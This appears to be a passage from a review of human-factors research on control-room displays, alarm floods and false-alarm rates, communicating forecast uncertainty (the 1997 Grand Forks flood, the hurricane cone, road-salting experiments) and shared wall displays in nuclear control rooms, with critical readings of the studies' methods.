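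Catherine Burns and colleagues tested the idea with licensed operators and reported how the displays affected situation awareness in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (2008). *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports task performance from the same experiment. Six crews, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, worked in a full simulator of a boiling water reactor at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The new displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the turbine operators.

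They used three kinds of display. The traditional screens reproduced the plant's old wall panels, with diagrams of pipes and valves. The "advanced" screens kept the diagrams and added small trend graphs and other graphics where process experts thought they would help. The ecological screens followed the method described above. All three had the same alarms.

Each crew went through six scenarios. Written procedures covered the fault in three of them but not in the other three. The researchers separated the opening minutes, when operators monitored the plant and had to detect a problem, from the 30 to 40 minutes they then spent trying to deal with it. Experts had written out the best response to each scenario beforehand, and one of these experts watched the operators and scored them from 0 to 3 on each item of that response.

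Operators performed clearly better with the ecological displays only when detecting a problem that the procedures did not cover. Performance hardly differed between displays when procedures applied, or once the operators had begun to respond. Averaged over all conditions, the type of display made no significant difference. Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern on two separate measures of awareness, but operators with the ecological displays sometimes did worse on a single measure. Theory had predicted that these displays would help operators both detect and deal with unfamiliar faults, and the results support only the prediction about detection.

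That part is valuable, because the crews at Three Mile Island and Texas City each missed a problem that their procedures did not help them recognise. But the evidence is thin, because with six crews, each combination of display, scenario type and phase has only six scores. The performance and awareness results agree, but they come from the same operators on the same days, so they are not independent confirmations. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the performance scores for operators' reported workload. Both newer designs seemed to reduce workload, so the adjustment may have removed part of their benefit. A plant manager choosing between displays would want to see the unadjusted scores too.

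Other experiments have found no benefit from changing a display. Bowden, in a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, compared several designs for a process-control task. He froze the simulation to ask questions about awareness, and measured how quickly people predicted and responded to deviations. He concluded that how a display presented and oriented its information was "inconsequential" for both awareness and performance. How people managed competing tasks strongly affected their performance and workload, but only mildly affected their awareness.

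"Inconsequential" is too strong a word for a null result, since an experiment may miss a real difference. Bowden also found that older and more experienced participants had lower awareness, so his task may not have drawn on the knowledge that real operators rely on. His finding need not conflict with the one from Halden, though. Rearranging readings is a smaller change than adding the mass and energy balances that link them, and only the balances give operators information they would otherwise have to work out.

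### Alarm floods

Alarms are the usual remedy for the keyhole effect, because they draw attention to pages no one is watching. They work well for a single fault in an otherwise normal plant. But in a serious upset, one fault can set off dozens of alarms. If a pump stops, the flow beyond it drops, the tank feeding it fills up, and anything the flow was cooling gets hotter. Each of these measurements has its own alarm, with a threshold engineers chose for normal running. The operator then gets a long list of alarms that mixes the original fault with its consequences.

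Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that the excessive number of alarms at Milford Haven made the operators' response less effective. Their screens had no overview of the process, so they had to piece together what was happening from detailed pages and a stream of alarms. In 1997 HSE recommended that control systems include an overview and, where appropriate, a summary of the material balance. Eight years later, the screens at Texas City had neither. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the control system there did not calculate a material balance, and the operators did not know how to work one out.

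The best-known limits on alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body. It rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, it rates up to ten alarms as manageable and more than a hundred as definitely excessive. The crew at Three Mile Island had about a hundred alarms within minutes.

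An average alarm rate can hide a flood of alarms. A target average of one alarm every ten minutes allows 72 in a 12-hour shift, and a plant would meet it even if all 72 arrived within the same 15 minutes. The guide therefore sets a separate limit for upsets. To meet that limit, engineers can rank alarms by urgency or suppress those that follow from a known event, such as low-flow alarms after a pump has stopped. However, suppression can hide a second, unrelated fault that produces the same alarm.

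At Texas City, the tower's high-level alarm stayed lit throughout the startup because operators routinely filled the tower past the alarm's threshold, so it gave them no information. The alarm on the drum that caught the overflow did not register until the moment of the explosion, at 1:20:04 p.m., along with hundreds of others.

### Why most alarms can be false

Every alarm threshold is a compromise between missing real faults and raising false alarms. Vargas explains that designers usually set thresholds low enough to catch even slight deviations, because a missed fault might destroy the plant. The share of alarms that are false then depends on how rare the faults are.

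Suppose an alarm system checks a plant 10,000 times and a fault is present in 1 per cent of the checks. The alarm sounds in 95 per cent of the checks with a fault (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95 per cent of those without one (its specificity).

- In the 100 checks with a fault, the alarm sounds 95 times.
- In the 9,900 checks without a fault, it sounds 495 times.
- It sounds 590 times altogether, and 95 ÷ 590 is about 16 per cent.

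Suppose 100 of 10,000 readings come from real faults, and an alarm system classifies 95 per cent of both faulty and normal readings correctly. It raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about five out of six alarms are false. If faults are ten times rarer, fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms are true. Improving the sensitivity hardly helps, because even a system that caught every fault would have only 100 true alarms out of 595, or about 17 per cent. To make half the alarms true, engineers would have to raise the specificity to about 99 per cent.

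An operator who has learned that most alarms are false may reasonably finish another job before checking the next alarm. But an alarm that is right only 16 per cent of the time can still be useful. When it sounds, the chance of a fault rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6, which justifies a quick check, though perhaps not an immediate shutdown. A graded warning, which shows how likely the fault is, would make it easier to see which response is justified.

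A second alarm can help a great deal if it doesn't share the first one's faults. If two such alarms watch the same tank, err independently and both sound, the chance of a real fault rises to about 78 per cent. If the first sounds and the second stays silent, the chance falls back to 1 per cent, where it was before the first alarm. An operator is therefore right to be reassured by a silent backup, provided that it works. If it is broken, the chance remains at 16 per cent, the same as with the first alarm alone.

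The board operator at Texas City was reassured because a level alarm had not sounded, but the alarm was broken. He was unlikely to discover the fault because neither the procedures nor the training materials gave the level at which the alarm should sound. Technicians had begun testing the unit's critical alarms the day before, but a supervisor told them that the startup was under way and there was no time for more checks. The supervisor then initialled the startup procedure to show that the checks were complete.

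## Showing uncertainty so that people can act on it

When a warning gives the probability of a fault or a flood, the person in charge still has to decide how high that probability must be to justify acting. Since the 1950s, meteorologists have used the cost-loss rule to decide this, comparing the cost of protection with the damage it would prevent.

Suppose a flood barrier costs $10,000 to put up and would save a warehouse from $100,000 of damage. If the owner does nothing on many such occasions, the average loss each time is the probability of a flood, p, multiplied by $100,000. The barrier costs $10,000 every time, flood or no flood. The owner should therefore put it up when p × 100,000 is more than 10,000, which means when p is above 10 per cent. If protection costs C and avoids a loss of L, the rule is:

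protect when p > C/L

At a 4 per cent chance of flooding, the expected damage is $4,000, so the owner saves $6,000 on average by not putting up the barrier. At 30 per cent, the expected damage is $30,000 and the barrier is worth its $10,000 cost, although the warehouse will probably stay dry. A neighbour with only $20,000 of stock to protect should put up a barrier only if the chance is above 50 per cent. A forecaster who announces only "flood" or "no flood" has to pick one cut-off for both owners, and it will be wrong for at least one of them.

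The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, so an owner who would be ruined by a single flood has good reason to act at a lower probability. The rule also depends on reliable probabilities: floods forecast at 20 per cent should happen about 20 per cent of the time.

A single best estimate leaves out the probability used in the rule. Suppose a road manager faces the same costs, and the forecast low is 35°F on both a settled night and a changeable one. Forecast errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees on the settled night and 4 on the changeable one. The chance of 32°F or below is then about 7 per cent on the first night and 23 per cent on the second. The manager should salt the roads only on the changeable night, but can't distinguish the two nights from the 35°F estimate alone.

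### Grand Forks, 1997

The Red River of the North runs between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. On 13 February 1997 the US National Weather Service warned of "severe" spring flooding, meaning a river level at or above the record of 48.8 feet. The Army Corps of Engineers, which raises emergency levees, asked for numbers. On 27 February the Weather Service forecast a crest of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if a normal amount did.

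The agency repeated the figure of 49 feet throughout March. On 5 and 6 April a blizzard brought one to three inches of precipitation, already more than normal. Forecasters then dropped the words "with normal precipitation" but kept the 49-foot figure. On 14 April they issued their first proper forecast of the crest, 50 feet, and over the next four days they raised it in small steps. By the time the river reached 54 feet, on the evening of 18 April, levees had failed on both sides. The river peaked at 54.35 feet. The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* of its review of the flood put the damage around the two cities at $3.6 billion, with no deaths directly attributable to the flooding. Residents spray-painted messages on their damaged homes, and MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) quotes one that mocked the 49-foot figure.

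People who used the forecasts understood them in different ways. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another part of the review, reports from interviews that some took the crest forecast as a maximum and others took it as certain. Those who allowed for error put it at 2 to 10 per cent of the predicted crest, which for 49 feet is at most 4.9 feet, but the forecast missed by 5.35 feet. Many people also read 47.5 and 49 feet as the lowest and highest possible levels, although the two numbers only came from two assumptions about the weather. The 49-foot figure also reassured people who might otherwise have worried, because it was just 0.2 feet above the record flood of 1979, which the city had survived.

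The agency had the data to give a better answer. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* lists its earlier spring outlooks for East Grand Forks beside the levels the river then reached. In 11 outlooks between 1980 and 1996, the river rose more than 2 feet above the normal-precipitation figure twice, once by 4.3 feet. Two in eleven is a crude estimate from a small sample, and few of those floods were near the record. But even a 5 per cent chance of losing $3.6 billion is an expected loss of $180 million, and by the cost-loss rule the cities could have justified spending up to that much on levees sure to hold. Nobody knew in March how large the loss would be, but a flood would clearly cost far more than adding a few feet of clay to the levees.

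The forecasters also had a problem with their own display. They predicted the river's flow and converted it into a level using a rating curve, which plots past levels against past flows. On 14 April, they predicted a flow beyond the top of the curve, so the software automatically extended the curve. Their screen showed this with a visual cue but gave no explicit warning. At Grand Forks, a nearly flat channel and several bridges made the water stand higher than the extended curve indicated.

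The evidence doesn't show that a stated probability would have saved the cities. The vague word "severe" was accurate and the precise figure was wrong, yet the Corps used the figure to obtain $8 million for early flood work. The agency had generally qualified its forecasts, but users still thought them more precise than they were. When asked what they would prefer, some users wanted a single best estimate. Others wanted a range but said they would use only its top value, or wanted one only if it was narrow, about two feet, which would also have been falsely precise. Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, reported that emergency managers still received single expected water levels, which could be wrong by several feet.

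### Numbers, words and ranges

A numerical probability is the easiest form to use with the cost-loss rule. If a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that the river will pass 52 feet, anyone whose property floods at 52 feet can compare 20 per cent with their own C/L. People whose property floods at 50 feet need the probability for that level, so a forecaster serving a whole town has to give probabilities for several levels.

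Verbal probabilities, such as "likely" or "a slight chance", spare readers the arithmetic, but readers have to guess what they mean. For example, the US National Hurricane Center describes its regular storm map as showing the "probable" track of the storm's centre, using zones meant to contain the centre two-thirds of the time. Its experimental map shows a "likely track area", which is meant to contain the centre 90 per cent of the time. Few readers would guess that "likely" meant a much higher probability than "probable".

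An interval gives a range and the chance that the outcome will fall inside it, for example an 80 per cent chance of a crest between 46 and 53 feet. If the remaining 20 per cent splits evenly above and below the range, the river has a 10 per cent chance of passing 53 feet, and a levee manager who will accept at most a 10 per cent chance of overtopping should build to that height. To work this out, the reader needs both the percentage and the way the remainder splits. If the percentage is missing, people may take the ends of the range as the lowest and highest crests possible.

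A forecaster can also do this conversion for the user. The National Hurricane Center (2026) maps the depth of coastal flooding that has a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded at each place, and describes it as a reasonable worst case. A homeowner who would act once the chance of flooding reaches 10 per cent can use this map without calculating anything, because if the mapped depth is higher than the doorstep, the house has a more than 10 per cent chance of flooding.

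### How the Hurricane Center draws its cone

The best-known picture of uncertainty is probably the hurricane cone, a shaded area that widens along a storm's forecast track. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) marks where it expects the storm's centre to be at 12, 24, 36 hours and so on, up to five days ahead. It then draws a circle around each point, large enough to contain two-thirds of its forecast errors for that lead time over the previous five years. The cone is the smooth outline around all the circles. For Atlantic storms in 2026, *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* gives the circles a radius of 39 nautical miles (45 miles) at one day, 95 (109 miles) at three days and 200 (230 miles) at five days.

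Because of this method, the circles are the same size for every storm in an ocean basin that year, even if forecasters find one storm much harder to predict than another. The two-thirds chance applies to each circle separately, so the chance that a storm's centre will be inside every circle at the forecast time is lower. But a storm that moves more slowly than forecast can be outside the circle for that time and still be inside the cone, because it is in the area covered by an earlier circle. So no single percentage applies to the whole cone.

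The most common misreading of the hurricane cone is that it contains every possible track. Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*, cites a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians in which nearly half believed this. Researchers call this misreading the containment effect. People also assume the damage will stay inside the cone, although the cone describes only the path of the storm's centre. In 2022 Hurricane Ian came ashore near Fort Myers, towards the right-hand edge of its cone, less than 36 hours after the central forecast had pointed near Tampa Bay. The sea flooded the coast as far south as Naples, well outside the cone. Other viewers focus on the line down the middle, or think the widening shape shows the storm growing.

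This year the Center's standard map began to show hurricane warnings inland as well as on the coast, which should help people who are far from the sea but within reach of the wind. Better forecasts have also made the Atlantic cone 4 to 8 per cent smaller than in 2025. But a storm's wind and floods don't shrink with the forecast error, so a smaller cone leaves more of the damage outside it.

An experimental version of the cone runs alongside the current one. It uses ellipses instead of circles because, four or five days ahead, forecasters misjudge a storm's speed more than its direction. Each axis of an ellipse is based on the 90th percentile of the corresponding error, and the Center expects the storm's centre to fall within each ellipse 90 per cent of the time. That figure may be too high. If each axis is simply the 90th percentile of its own error, and the two errors are independent and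 normally distributed, an ellipse would contain the centre only about 74 per cent of the time, since a storm can be both late and off course. The cone around all the ellipses would contain it more often.

A wider cone will contain more storms, but each year it will also include more people who end up largely unaffected. Engineers face the same trade-off when they set an alarm threshold. According to Henson, the two-thirds figure has been a working compromise since 2007. The Center is collecting comments on the new cone until 30 November 2026, which can show whether people like it, but only an experiment could test whether it helps them make better decisions.

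### Drawing many tracks instead of one cone

An ensemble display shows a storm's possible tracks as separate lines. Forecasters produce these tracks by running a computer model many times with slightly different starting conditions, or by generating them from past forecast errors. The storm is more likely to go where the lines bunch together and less likely to go where they thin out. The display has no border that readers could mistake for a limit on where the storm can go.

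Ian Ruginski and colleagues compared five ways of drawing the same hurricane forecasts, including three kinds of cone and one ensemble. They asked people how much damage a storm would do at a given place. With the cones, people expected more damage on the central path later in the forecast than earlier, but with the ensemble they expected less. People who saw the cones were also more likely to say that the display showed the hurricane getting bigger.

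Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) tested this explanation in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*. In their first experiment, 179 students at the University of Utah saw forecasts for two real hurricanes, drawn either as a cone or as an ensemble. A red dot marked an oil rig at one of 12 places on the map. Each student made 72 estimates of either the storm's diameter or its wind speed when it reached the rig, assuming that it would hit. Neither display gave information about the storm's future size or strength, but students who saw the cone still tended to judge that the storm would grow.

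The ensemble also misled people. In further experiments, they predicted more damage to a rig under one of the lines than to a rig between lines, according to PreventionWeb's summary of the work. The lines are only a sample of possible tracks, and another run would put them elsewhere, so a family could stay or leave because of where one line happened to fall. Padilla and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the display to suit the task. An ensemble is more useful to an official deciding which stretch of coast to evacuate than to a resident looking up one house.

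An animation avoids fixed lines by showing one possible outcome after another. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman and her colleagues call such animations hypothetical outcome plots. A viewer who sees a storm strike a town in 3 frames out of 20 can estimate the chance by counting, without knowing statistics, though watching enough frames takes patience. *Dynamic ensembles versus cones of uncertainty* (2020) applied the idea to hurricanes. Participants decided whether to evacuate towns at different distances from the storm's most likely path. Those who watched moving tracks were more likely than those who saw a cone to evacuate outlying towns that were still at risk, but less likely to evacuate towns near the middle.

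Fewer evacuations in the middle might mean that people understood the odds, since even a town on the central path may well escape, but that wouldn't make staying the right decision. If staying and being hit would be twenty times as bad as leaving, people should leave at any chance above 5 per cent, and the chance for a town on the central path would often be far higher. A display can give people a more accurate sense of the probability and still lead them to a worse choice if they don't know at what probability they should act.

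Experts make some of the same mistakes as novices. Padilla and colleagues cite studies in which trained researchers misread error bars. Their own paper describes locations inside the cone as having a 66 per cent chance of being struck by the storm's centre. This cannot be literally true, because two towns on opposite sides of a circle 400 nautical miles across cannot both have a two-in-three chance of a direct hit. In the Florida survey, better-educated people were sometimes more likely to misread parts of the cone. It is less clear how often working forecasters or emergency managers make such errors, because the experiments mostly tested students. *Multiple Hazard Uncertainty Visualization Challenges and Paths Forward* concludes that every existing way of drawing a hurricane's path causes some misunderstanding.

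### Salting the roads

The experiments on maps mostly asked people what they thought a storm would do. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, used a computer game about icy roads to study what people do when their choices cost money (*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, 2012). *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the game in detail.

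Each player managed a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing on a mild night but brought a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to 32°F or below. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above about 17 per cent (1,000 ÷ 6,000). Players earned a few real dollars if they managed their budget well. All of them saw a forecast low. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). Some saw a recommendation to salt or not instead of a probability, which a computer worked out from the 17 per cent threshold.

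LeClerc analysed 284 students. He scored each choice by its expected cost, so that a player who gambled foolishly and got lucky gained no credit. These are the results for the players who began with the more accurate forecasts:

| Forecast | Extra cost per night compared with the best choices | Trust (1–5) | Salted when the chance was 10–16% (a mistake) | Did not salt when the chance was 17–23% (a mistake) |
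|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| With recommendation | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| With percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| With frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Players who saw a probability in either form made decisions that cost less than those of players who saw only a temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. The recommendation on its own made no significant difference to cost or trust, although anyone who followed it every night would have played perfectly. Probabilities also helped when LeClerc doubled the forecast errors, which raised the chance of freezing on a typical night. On nights when salting was the right choice both before and after this change, players with probabilities went from salting 64 per cent of the time to 72 per cent, while the others went from 63 per cent to 58 per cent.

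The benefit disappeared among players who saw the inaccurate forecasts first, and their trust stayed lower even after the forecasts improved. The last column of the table is more worrying. On nights when the chance of ice was small but high enough to justify salting, players who saw a percentage failed to salt 65 per cent of the time, presumably because 20 per cent sounded too low to bother about.

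Players' accounts of their own strategy support this. Only 2 of the 155 who saw a probability mentioned weighing the cost against the penalty. Those who described a cut-off put it at around 30 per cent on average, nearly twice what it should have been. They understood the forecast well enough but used the wrong cut-off.

### "Less data and more decision-level information"

Many officials would rather not have probabilities at all. In 2013 Major General Michael Walsh of the Army Corps of Engineers told a meeting of atmospheric scientists that 61 models of a storm's track did not help his people. "We need less data and more decision-level information," he said. The objection is reasonable from someone who has to order an evacuation by a certain hour. It rests on at least three testable claims: that showing uncertainty confuses people, reduces their trust in forecasters, and delays action.

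The road-salting results are evidence against the claim that showing uncertainty confuses people, at least when they see a plain percentage and face a simple choice. Walsh may well be right that a tangle of 61 tracks is confusing. The evidence suggests that people put more trust in forecasts that show the probability. If the roads freeze after a forecast of 35°F, the forecast looks like a failure unless it included a 20 per cent chance of ice.

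Another of LeClerc's experiments tested how repeated false alarms affect trust. He changed the penalty to $5,000, which moved the threshold to 20 per cent, and varied how readily the computer recommended salting. Depending on the version, 53 to 68 per cent of its recommendations to salt proved unnecessary. Players who saw the chance of freezing beside the recommendation trusted the forecasts more, followed the advice more and made better decisions than those who saw the recommendation alone.

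The claim that people who see a probability put off a decision while they wait for a better forecast is harder to dismiss. The game could not show whether they do, because players had to choose every night. But it did show players failing to act on small chances that justified action, and most evacuation decisions involve such chances because the possible loss is so large. Orders without probabilities have a poor record too. As Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, 40 per cent of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders, despite a warning of "certain death".

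LeClerc proposes giving people both the probability and a recommendation. In an experiment with 170 students, players who had both did better than players who had only the temperature. Near the threshold, they made mistakes on 34 to 37 per cent of nights, compared with 41 per cent. He argues that the recommendation also made players less inclined to gamble on small chances, but his figures don't support this. When the chance was just high enough to justify salting, players with a percentage and a recommendation failed to salt on 60 per cent of nights, compared with 55 per cent for players with only the temperature. The experiment also had no group with the probability alone, so it cannot show how much the recommendation added.

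People seem to lack the threshold. In a separate experiment, LeClerc explained the 17 per cent rule to some players in full, including the arithmetic, and they did no better overall than players who got the recommendation without the explanation. But those players never saw the nightly chance of freezing, so they had nothing to compare with the 17 per cent. The players who saw the nightly chance had to work out the threshold, and hardly any did. An obvious next experiment would show players both numbers together, for example "chance of ice 20 per cent; salt above 17 per cent".

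## Shared wall displays and personal workstations

In control rooms with instrument panels, people could see both the plant's readings and what their colleagues were doing. A supervisor who saw an operator walk to the feedwater panel and reach for a switch knew roughly what was about to happen and could object. When plants replaced the panels with computers, each operator could run several systems from one seat in front of a few screens, so a supervisor across the room could no longer see whether an operator was shutting a valve or reading a graph.

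Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024), in *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays*, trace the return of large wall displays to this change. Researchers in the 2000s worried that crews who could no longer see one another's work would lose track of what the team was doing and communicate less well. Designers responded by putting some of the plant information back on the wall. A shared display is one that the whole crew sees at once, usually on a wall. In control rooms it is usually also an overview display.

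Advocates of a shared wall display expect it to let the crew reason from the same picture, point to it, and see the effects of each other's actions. They also expect it to ease the keyhole effect, because nobody has to call it up. But an overview page on every desk would also save operators from searching and give them all the same readings. The case for a wall therefore depends on what people gain from looking at one surface together.

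A wall display also has room for less information than its size suggests. A display 6 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, seen from 6 metres away, looks the same size as a strip 60 centimetres wide and 15 centimetres high seen from 60 centimetres. If its text has to be as readable as text on a workstation, the designer has less room than on one ordinary monitor and must leave out most of the plant.

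### One large screen or three small ones

Large screens were already common in military command centres by the time Brown and Leupp complained, in *Team Performance with Large and Small Screen Displays* (1985), that the usual reasons for installing them were weak. Little earlier research had compared them with individual screens. In the 1960s, Smith and Duggar found that teams searched and counted 15 per cent faster with a large screen. However, all their teams got feedback on a large screen, so those working from a small one had to look back and forth between two screens five feet apart.

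At a US Air Force laboratory, Brown and Leupp gave eight three-person teams a task that required coordination. Red and blue shapes moved across the screen, and processing a shape in time could earn points for one particular person, a pair or all three. Person A might have to choose between a shape worth 5 points alone and one worth 8 points with person B. They should work together only if B's best solo shape is worth less than 3 points, so A needs to know B's options. The teams played under high and moderate time pressure, sometimes with one large screen and sometimes with three individual monitors. With both setups, they sat in the same seats, saw the same information and could talk freely.

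Teams averaged 85.4 points per trial with the large screen and 87.6 with the individual monitors, a difference that chance could easily produce. Given how much the teams varied, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points in favour of the large screen to 7 or 8 points against it. The large screen is therefore unlikely to help much with this task, though it could help a little.

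Teams using the large screen did worst when it was new to them and time was short. In the first session under high time pressure, teams scored 64.3 points with the large screen and 72.5 with the monitors. By the second session the scores were 71.8 and 71.5. This pattern narrowly missed statistical significance, but Brown and Leupp suggest that teams may need extra training before they use a large display under stress.

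Characters on their large screen also looked about a third smaller than those on the monitors. They were 0.75 inches high at a distance of 105 inches, while those on the monitors were 0.19 inches high at 18 inches. Participants complained that the large screen was dim, too. A better projector might have removed the early disadvantage.

Participants often said that the large screen helped them communicate and that the monitors isolated them. But they scored no better with the large screen, and only eight of the 24 preferred it, while ten preferred the monitors. Perhaps poorer visibility offset the benefit of easier communication, as Brown and Leupp suggest. However, the monitors in this experiment all showed the same thing. In a real control room each operator opens different pages, and a wall display might be more useful there because people cannot otherwise see what their colleagues see.

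### Seeing a partner's screen

Two later studies for the US Air Force used a game in which the players did have different information. In *Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays* (Bolstad and Endsley, 1998), an "intelligence officer" identified approaching aircraft from three sensors that sometimes disagreed, and an "air commander" decided which to shoot down. Sixteen pairs of volunteers each played five ten-minute rounds with a barrier between the partners and five with their monitors six inches apart, so that each could see the other's screen. Half the pairs began with the barrier. The "shared display" was therefore a view of a partner's workstation rather than a wall overview.

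Officers identified aircraft more slowly when they could see the commander's screen, probably because they spent time looking at it. They were fastest when the barrier went up after five rounds of sharing. Pairs who began behind the barrier collected the most penalty points, an average of 244 per round, mainly for enemy aircraft that reached the base. Bolstad and Endsley conclude that seeing a partner's screen slowed people down at first but taught them the partner's job, and that they kept this knowledge when they could no longer see the screen.

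Practice may account for part of the later improvement, since pairs in the second half had already played for 50 minutes. But penalties did not fall significantly from round to round within either half, so practice alone is not an obvious explanation.

Half the pairs in the same experiment learned about each other's jobs by reading each other's instructions and discussing a joint strategy before they began. They averaged about 150 penalty points per round, compared with 218 for pairs who knew only their own role. If a shared display helps mainly by teaching people what their colleagues do, a manager could get much of the benefit much more cheaply by training operators in each other's roles.

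Bolstad and Endsley (1999), in *The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness*, then tried showing players less. Eighteen new pairs played a harder version of the game in which the reliability of each sensor changed as the aircraft carrying it moved. The commander's radar screen showed where those aircraft were, but the officer needed the information to judge which sensor to trust. Six pairs played under each of these conditions:

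- **No shared display.** A barrier separated the players, and they had to ask each other for anything they needed.
- **Full copy.** Each player could see the whole of the partner's monitor.
- **Abstracted display.** A small panel on each player's own screen showed selected information from the partner's. The officer saw the current reliability of each sensor and a list of aircraft in order of distance from the base. The commander saw the sensor readings behind each identification.

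Pairs with the full copy earned fewer reward points and more penalties than pairs with no shared display. Pairs with the abstracted display earned about as many reward points as those with no shared display and slightly fewer penalties, but the overall difference in penalties was not significant.

The effect depended on workload. With three or fewer aircraft on the screen, the type of display made no significant difference, presumably because the players had time to talk. With six or nine, penalties were lowest with the abstracted display. The full copy of the partner's screen was especially harmful with nine aircraft, when players most needed information from their partner but had the least time to look for it.

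Pairs with the full copy followed each other's priorities most closely but scored worst. Over half the aircraft their officers identified were ones the commander had asked about, compared with under a fifth in the other conditions. Commanders with either kind of shared display told their officers less, because the officers could read facts such as sensor reliability for themselves. A crew that talks little may still be well informed, so researchers should not use the amount of talk as a measure of teamwork.

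There are two reasons for caution about the advantage of the abstracted display. Bolstad and Endsley analysed 162 trials as independent results, but the 54 trials in each condition came from only six pairs. One unusually good pair would count nine times, so the evidence is weaker than the significance tests make it look. The abstracted information also appeared on the player's own screen, while the full copy was on the monitor next to it. Players may have done better because they had less to read, because they did not have to look away, or for both reasons.

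For *The influence of sharing displays on team situation awareness and performance*, Banks and McKeran (2006) had pairs run a simulated process plant with or without shared displays and coded what they said to each other. Sharing affected performance more during unexpected faults than during routine work. Among pairs with shared displays, those that did not need to keep questioning each other to stay aware of the situation performed better. When a fault occurs, a crew must work out what is wrong and agree what to do, and a shared display can shorten that discussion.

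### Tests with licensed nuclear operators

Studies with real operators have produced mixed results. According to Fernandes and colleagues' summary, Kortschot, Jamieson and Wheeler (2018), in *Efficacy of Group-View Displays in Nuclear Control Rooms*, doubted that large displays improve situation awareness, communication or diagnosis as expected. They argued that a display's content and design matter more than its size and layout.

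The most favourable result comes from the control room of the Halden research reactor in Norway. *Overview Displays for Nuclear Control Rooms* (Braseth and Fernandes, 2024) describes a 2019 study there in which two-person crews handled a series of scenarios. With a large overview display, crews had better awareness, performed better and reported less workload, and the gap between stronger and weaker crews narrowed. A second study at the same reactor a year later did not clearly replicate these results. Crews performed acceptably with and without the display, which had no clear effect on workload or communication. Operators said they used it for planning and long-term monitoring.

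In *Exploring the Effects of Large Screen Overview Displays*, Fernandes, Braseth and colleagues (2020) asked licensed operators short questions about the state of a simulated plant instead of running scenarios. The operators worked alone or in teams, using either the large screen or the workstations. They answered more accurately with the workstations but tended to answer faster with the large screen. Teams were faster and more accurate than individuals with either display.

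The two experiments that Fernandes and colleagues published in 2024 used a similar method. Each operator worked alone and had up to ten minutes to answer 30 questions on a tablet, such as "What is the total Auxiliary Feed Water flow?" Every operator did this with the workstation displays only, with the overview display only, and with both.

| | Matching overview | Tiled overview |
|---|---|---|
| Design | One large picture in the same style as the workstations | Eight tiles, with different colour codes from the workstations |
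| Operators | 12, all from pressurised water reactors | 13, from pressurised and boiling water reactors |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Average time per answer | 9.0 seconds | 15.2 seconds |

With the matching overview, accuracy and speed were about the same in all three conditions. With the tiled overview, operators were fastest but least accurate when they had both kinds of display. None of these differences was statistically significant, but Fernandes and colleagues see a trend. They suggest that inconsistent displays may take more mental effort to use because operators have to switch between two sets of conventions.

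Consistent colours may help operators answer faster, but the operators' backgrounds could explain most of the difference in speed between the two experiments. The simulator represented a pressurised water reactor. In the experiment with the tiled display, operators from boiling water reactors took about twice as long per answer as the others, a difference of about 10 seconds. The operators from pressurised water reactors therefore took roughly 10 seconds, close to the 9 seconds in the experiment with the matching display. The tiled display also differed in layout and amount of detail, and its designers had made it for another control room. To isolate the effect of consistency, researchers would have to show similar operators the same overview twice and change only the colours.

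### Why operators value displays that tests barely favour

Fernandes, Bloch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Perceived Usefulness and Usability of Overview Displays in Nuclear Control Rooms* that the nuclear industry has used overview displays for years with little evidence of how they affect crew performance. *Full Scale Evaluation of How Task-Based Overview Displays Impact Operator Workload* gives a lack of evidence as the reason American nuclear plants run without various newer control-room technologies.

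Operators are mostly positive about large overview displays. Braseth and Fernandes interviewed 28 operators, in eight crews, after they had run full-scale scenarios with one of two such displays. The operators liked having a stable picture they did not need to navigate, and said it helped them set priorities and diagnose incidents. They felt it gave the crew a shared experience and included the supervisor, who sat at the back. They also complained about small text, alarms that did not stand out enough, and graphics that differed from those on their workstations.

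These opinions are useful for design but weak evidence of better performance. The crews gave them in group interviews, where people may go along with their colleagues, and only one crew had used an overview display before. The interviewers also came from the institute that developed the display concept. According to the trade journal NEI Magazine, the institute's design team has applied the concept commercially in the petroleum industry. Impressions can also differ from results, as in Brown and Leupp's experiment, where participants thought the large screen helped them communicate but scored no higher with it.

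The question-answering experiments left out most of what a wall display is for. The experimenters had already opened the right pages and told operators not to touch the screens, so the workstation condition involved no navigation. In 2022 Hildebrandt, a researcher at Halden, had suggested that an overview might help because operators don't have to search for information. Operators in the 2024 experiments also worked alone, so they didn't need to follow a colleague's actions or reach agreement with anyone. The experiments therefore tested how well people could find a number on a screen, and at 90 per cent accuracy most of them had little room to improve.

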